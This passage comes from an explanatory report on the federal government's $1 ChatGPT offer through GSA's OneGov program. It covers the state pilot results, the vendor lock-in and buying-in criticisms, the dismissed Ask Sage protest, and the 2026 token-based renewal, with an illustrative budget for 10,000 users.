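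Participants estimated that they saved 30 to 60 minutes a day or more. As in Pennsylvania, the department cautioned that they were not a representative sample, and it described no comparison group. In one participant's example, a comparison of audits took 20 seconds instead of 20 minutes. A participant warned that ChatGPT's comparisons of documents were correct but "not always complete", so users would have to spend some of the time saved on checking.

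The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer (2025) had promised an "independent, third-party analysis" by North Carolina Central University, but in the same announcement it said all three organisations, including OpenAI, would work on the report. The published version closely follows Pennsylvania's, and one sentence it presents as a participant's comment also appears word for word in a participant's quotation in Pennsylvania's report. The sentence may be left over from a template, but the repetition is a reason not to treat the two reports as fully separate evidence.

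The department liked the results enough to extend AI to all its staff in April 2026, after testing several AI systems. The North Carolina Department of State Treasurer's *Department of State Treasurer Announces Extensive Implementation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the pilot's productivity gain at "up to 10%", or roughly 48 minutes of an eight-hour day. Even that upper limit is well below Pennsylvania's average.

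### A federal evaluation at the CDC

The closest federal equivalent comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), part of HHS. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the CDC had used its tools for literature reviews that once took days or months, and had produced most initial reports in under 30 minutes. OpenAI also said that 92% of participating experts reported productivity gains, but it did not disclose how many experts took part or how the CDC measured the gains.

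CDC's *Considerations for Agentic Research in Public Health* describes an "internal exploratory evaluation" of Deep Research tools in 2025. This may be the same exercise, although the CDC did not name ChatGPT and gave no figures. It found the tools well suited to first drafts, policy scans and summaries of open sources, provided that a qualified expert checked the results. It advised against using them for work that needs statistical precision, and warned that they do not match the depth or rigor of a traditional literature review. The 30-minute reports were therefore probably not equivalent to the reviews that took months.

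## The $1 price, lock-in and the 2026 renewal

The most serious criticism of the $1 offer concerned what agencies would pay after it ended. Jessica Tillipman, associate dean for government procurement law studies at George Washington University, made this criticism most fully in a March 2026 paper on OneGov's promotional prices. She compared the prices to those of loss leaders, products that a shop sells below cost to attract customers who will spend more later.

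### How a $1 price could become expensive

The argument has four steps:

1. At $1, an agency has little reason to start small. It can give the tool to everyone without finding money in its budget.
2. Staff get used to it. They save prompts and projects, and managers plan work on the assumption that the tool will be there. The agency may also lose some of its ability to do the work another way.
3. Leaving becomes costly. Besides paying for a replacement, the agency has to approve it, retrain staff and rebuild their working methods.
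4. The supplier knows this, so the agency is in a weaker position at renewal than it was before it signed.

Tillipman thought the OneGov deals might not cause much technical lock-in, where an agency's data or software will not work with another supplier's product. She was more worried about behavioural lock-in, where people stay with a tool because changing is a nuisance. She told a webinar in August 2026 that she would "weep" if she had to destroy her own Claude account and the projects in it, FedScoop reported.

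The usual contract protections deal mainly with technical lock-in. A right to export chat histories lets an agency recover its files, but staff would still have to learn how to get good results from a different model. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, set a higher standard, that the government should be able to recreate its essential data, relationships and workflows with another provider.

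Nobody has published a measurement of how dependent federal staff became on ChatGPT. In Pennsylvania's pilot, nearly half the participants used it only occasionally, so strong dependence may be limited to a minority. FedScoop cited a Thomson Reuters study in which 27% of government professionals said they used AI tools their organisation had not approved. That suggests staff would resist losing AI altogether, but also that many are willing to use more than one product.

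ProPublica compared the OneGov prices with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered the government in the early 2020s, and concluded that such offers are not really free. The comparison is a fair warning about pricing, but it probably exaggerates how hard it would be to leave ChatGPT, because security software is usually much harder to replace than a chatbot.

Tillipman wanted GSA to settle the renewal price before agencies adopted the tools, arguing that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal." She also proposed limiting pilots, tracking how dependent agencies had become, and making public disclosure of full-term costs a condition of joining OneGov.

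The $1 offer had no published renewal price. In August 2026, Carahsoft's page stated only that pricing depended on the number of users. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop in December 2025 that he did not expect the renewal price to be $1. He expected suppliers to base it on usage during the promotion, which he welcomed as more transparent. With that usage data, the supplier would also enter negotiations knowing how much each agency relied on its product.

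### What the rule on buying-in requires

Tillipman also relied on the *Buying-in* section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. It defines buying-in as making an offer below expected cost in the hope of recovering the loss later, either by increasing the contract amount after award or by winning follow-on contracts at "artificially high prices".

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *3.501-2 General* provision does not ban low offers, but it requires a contracting officer to take appropriate action to stop a supplier recovering its buying-in losses through change orders, or through follow-on contracts "subject to cost analysis". The government should also seek a price commitment that covers as much of the program as is practical. It can do this with a multiyear contract priced as a single total, or with options to buy more at prices agreed in advance.

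The mandatory cost analysis probably did not help agencies renewing ChatGPT. It examines what the supplier spends to provide the product, whereas buyers of commercial software normally compare prices. The advice about price commitments was more relevant, but GSA does not appear to have secured one, since it announced no price for any period after the $1 offer.

It is also uncertain whether the offer was buying-in. OpenAI almost certainly lost money on an agency that gave ChatGPT to thousands of people for $1. But a company can accept a loss to win customers who will later pay its normal prices, without planning to charge them inflated ones. OpenAI has not published its costs or explained how it expected to recover them.

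GSA rewrote its version of FAR Part 3 while the offer was running. Koses (2025), in *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 3*, told GSA's contracting staff to use the new text starting November 3, 2025. He said it kept every subpart and most of the content, and did not list the buying-in rule among the parts removed.

### GSA's answers

GSA's main defence was that a cheap trial is safer than a long commitment to an untested product. GSA quoted Laura Stanton, the acting head of its Federal Acquisition Service, as saying that agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition". Another senior GSA official compared the AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s, when committing to AltaVista or Ask Jeeves would have been a mistake because Google was about to overtake them.

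This is a good argument for a short contract, but not for leaving out a renewal price. With an option to renew at a fixed price, an agency could have known its future costs and still declined to renew.

GSA argued in its OneGov FAQ that the strategy does not limit competition or create lock-in, because agencies remain free to choose products and manufacturers still compete with one another. OpenAI did have real competition, starting six days after the ChatGPT announcement, when GSA (2025) announced a $1 deal for Anthropic's Claude, open to all three branches of government. Google charged $0.47 per agency for Gemini, xAI $0.42 for Grok and Perplexity $0.25 for its research tool. By May 2026 an agency could have ordered all five for $3.14, although it would have had to approve each for use.

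GSA also pointed to competition on individual orders, which is less convincing because an agency could place a $1 order without seeking a second quote. More importantly, Tillipman was concerned about how hard it would be to leave a product a year later, and being free to choose it at the start does not make leaving easy.

### M-25-22 and GAO's review of AI purchasing

In M-25-22, issued in April 2025, the White House budget office had already told agencies to plan for lock-in. It asked them to seek proposals that offer knowledge transfer, portable data and models, clear licensing terms and transparent prices. It also said that their contracts should address lock-in directly, and that agencies that decide not to extend a contract should work with the supplier to carry out the contract's terms on data and other rights.

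Most of these steps assume an agency writes its own solicitation or contract. An agency taking the $1 offer used terms GSA and Carahsoft had already agreed on, so GSA was much better placed than the agency to follow the memorandum. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) described a similar problem at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Officials there used an existing contract for a different AI tool because it was quicker, then found they could not require the supplier to test the tool after award.

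GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies and interviewed officials at a fifth. Officials at all five said AI costs were hard to understand and they were unsure how suppliers priced licences and services. In the most extreme example, the Army rejected a proposal to supply targeting software for about $300,000 a year per vehicle, or more than $500 million a year in total. Other Army officials said buyers often overlook the computing infrastructure a system needs over time, so an agency can end up with a tool it cannot afford to keep.

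The sample was small, and GAO did not assess whether $1 was a good price for ChatGPT. But its findings support one of the critics' points, that agencies were poorly prepared to estimate a renewal bill. GAO also found that the four agencies were not systematically recording lessons from their AI purchases. It recommended that they start, and all four agreed.

### The Ask Sage protest

Ask Sage filed protests with GAO on August 15, 2025 against the OpenAI and Anthropic offers. Besides its security complaints, it objected to the price of the ChatGPT offer on several grounds:

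- An unlimited annual licence for $1 was inconsistent with commercial practice. Chaillan, its chief executive, argued that the FAR requires prices based on an established catalogue or the market.
- The offer risked "an impermissible vendor lock-in scenario" and would frustrate full and open competition in future.
- GSA had gone through Carahsoft, although the point of OneGov was to deal directly with manufacturers.

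Chaillan told Washington Technology that these were one-year deals "with no clear understanding of year two, three, four or five". Tillipman made essentially the same objection in her paper seven months later.

GSA asked GAO to dismiss the protest without considering these claims, arguing that Ask Sage was challenging a change to Carahsoft's existing contract, which is a matter of contract administration. GAO agreed. By law, GAO hears protests about the award or proposed award of a contract, and it generally does not review later changes. Ask Sage had conceded that it wanted GAO to undo the change.

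Ask Sage then argued that the $1 offer went beyond the scope of the original contract. GAO makes an exception for such changes because the government would otherwise have had to hold a competition for the extra work. But only an "interested party", meaning an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic stake, can use the exception. Ask Sage sold its own products through the same Carahsoft contract, which made it a supplier to Carahsoft and not a rival bidder. It replied that it competed with OpenAI in the same sales channel, but GAO did not accept this as a direct interest.

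GAO dismissed the protest on December 18, 2025, without ruling on whether the $1 price was lawful, whether it would cause lock-in or whether the product was secure enough. Neither GSA nor its critics can therefore cite the decision as support for their position on these questions. A company in a better position to protest might also have failed, because ChatGPT was already on the contract and a lower price is hard to describe as new work.

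### The 2026 agreement

GSA and OpenAI announced the successor on September 10, 2026. It runs for 27 months, from October 1, 2026 to December 31, 2028, and replaces the flat price with token-based pricing. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.

Agencies get 50% off their token usage, including in the FedRAMP-authorized version. OpenAI also waived its standard fee of $15 per user per month. There is no minimum order or spending commitment. Each agency places and pays for its own order. OpenAI limits the discount to "eligible first-party usage", so a buyer should check that a product qualifies.

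The agreement is open to all three branches of the federal government and to state, local and tribal governments, which together employ about 23 million people. These governments can buy directly from OpenAI, through resellers or through cloud marketplaces. Under the agreement, OpenAI offers its Daybreak Blue cybersecurity service at half price but charges the standard price for Daybreak Red, which supports more advanced security research.

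GSA described the result as "stable, discounted pricing". The two announcements specify the size of the discount but mention no cap on the list price it applies to. OpenAI must report usage and savings to GSA, but this requirement does not limit what an agency pays.

The agreement did take effect. On November 25, 2026, GSA listed it as available on its purchasing page, beside these rival offers:

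| Product | Price | Ends | Open to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise | 50% off tokens | December 2028 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Claude Enterprise | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | Federal, state, local, territorial and tribal |
| Gemini for Government | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 | Federal |
| Grok for Government Teams | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |
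| Perplexity Enterprise Pro | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | Federal |

The larger discount does not necessarily make ChatGPT cheaper than Claude. Each company sets its own list prices, and their models may use different numbers of tokens for the same task. An agency would have to run the same work through both to find out which costs less.

Google kept its promotional price. Its deal was due to end on September 30, but by late October the expiry date was November 15 (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). It has since moved to February 2027. Carahsoft's terms for Gemini require customers to renew at a per-user price afterwards, so agencies that switch to save money may face the same problem within months.

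### A renewal budget for 10,000 users

Suppose an agency gave ChatGPT to 10,000 employees for $1 and now has to budget for a year under the 2026 agreement. The example below uses these assumptions:

- The list price averages $5 per million tokens. This is a round number for illustration, not OpenAI's actual price.
- The agency pays for all its usage, with no free allowance, and usage is the same every month.
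- Training, integration and staff time are extra.

| | Low usage | High usage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 3,000, each using 0.5 million tokens a month | 7,000, each using 2 million tokens a month |
| Heavy users, such as programmers running coding agents | None | 500, each using 200 million tokens a month |
| Total tokens a month | 1.5 billion | 114 billion |
| Monthly cost at list price | $7,500 | $570,000 |
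| Monthly bill after the discount | $3,750 | $285,000 |
| **Annual bill** | **$45,000** | **$3.42 million** |

The high bill is 76 times the low one, though the number of employees and the discount are the same. Heavy users make up 5% of the workforce in the high case but account for about 88% of the cost. Forrester analyst Tracy Woo gave a similar warning about private companies, where "a small group of power users can drive a disproportionate share of costs". According to Wilkinson, the research firm Gartner also said that suppliers do not make clear how they count and bill tokens.

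At the old Schedule price of $191 per user, 10,000 subscriptions would have cost $1.91 million a year. The new agreement is cheaper if usage averages less than $382 per employee per year at list price, or about $32 a month, whatever token price is assumed. Many agencies with mostly occasional users should stay well below that threshold. GSA chose usage pricing for its own USAi suite for this reason, and told GAO that most employees were not expected to use the suite extensively.

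A 50% discount does not cap the bill. If OpenAI raised its list price by 20%, the high-usage agency would pay about $4.1 million. If its heavy users doubled their usage, it would pay $6.42 million. GSA warns on its purchasing page that usage costs can grow quickly, and advises agencies to set limits and review consumption reports. OpenAI offers spending controls, but an agency that enforces a strict limit may have to cut off staff access partway through the month.

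### How the critics' forecast held up

The critics were right that the price would rise, though GSA never promised that $1 would last. Their prediction that agencies would lose bargaining power looks too pessimistic so far. OpenAI offered half its normal usage price, dropped the user fee and asked for no commitment. Competition probably helped, since Google was still charging 47 cents and Anthropic was seeking a new deal. The terms also make it cheap for agencies to use two products at once, which reduces the risk of depending on one.

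The renewal prices are half the commercial rate, which is hard to call "artificially high", so the renewal does not look like the recovery stage of a buying-in scheme. OpenAI may still recover its earlier losses if usage grows enough, but that would be an ordinary commercial return on a promotion.

The weakest part of the renewal was its timing. GSA announced the terms 20 days before the $1 offer ended, and in August it had not answered FedScoop's questions about its plans. An agency that had planned around Carahsoft's user tiers now had to budget for tokens. Few agencies could have approved and introduced a rival product in 20 days, so those that didn't already have a second tool had little choice but to accept the new terms or interrupt their staff's access. Settling the next price before adoption, as Tillipman advised, would have prevented this.

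The same problem could return at the end of 2028, because neither GSA nor OpenAI has announced a price for the following year. If the discount and the fee waiver both lapsed and today's standard terms applied, the low-usage agency's annual bill would rise from $45,000 to about $1.89 million, mostly because of the $15 monthly fee per account. Closing the 7,000 unused accounts could reduce the bill to about $630,000.
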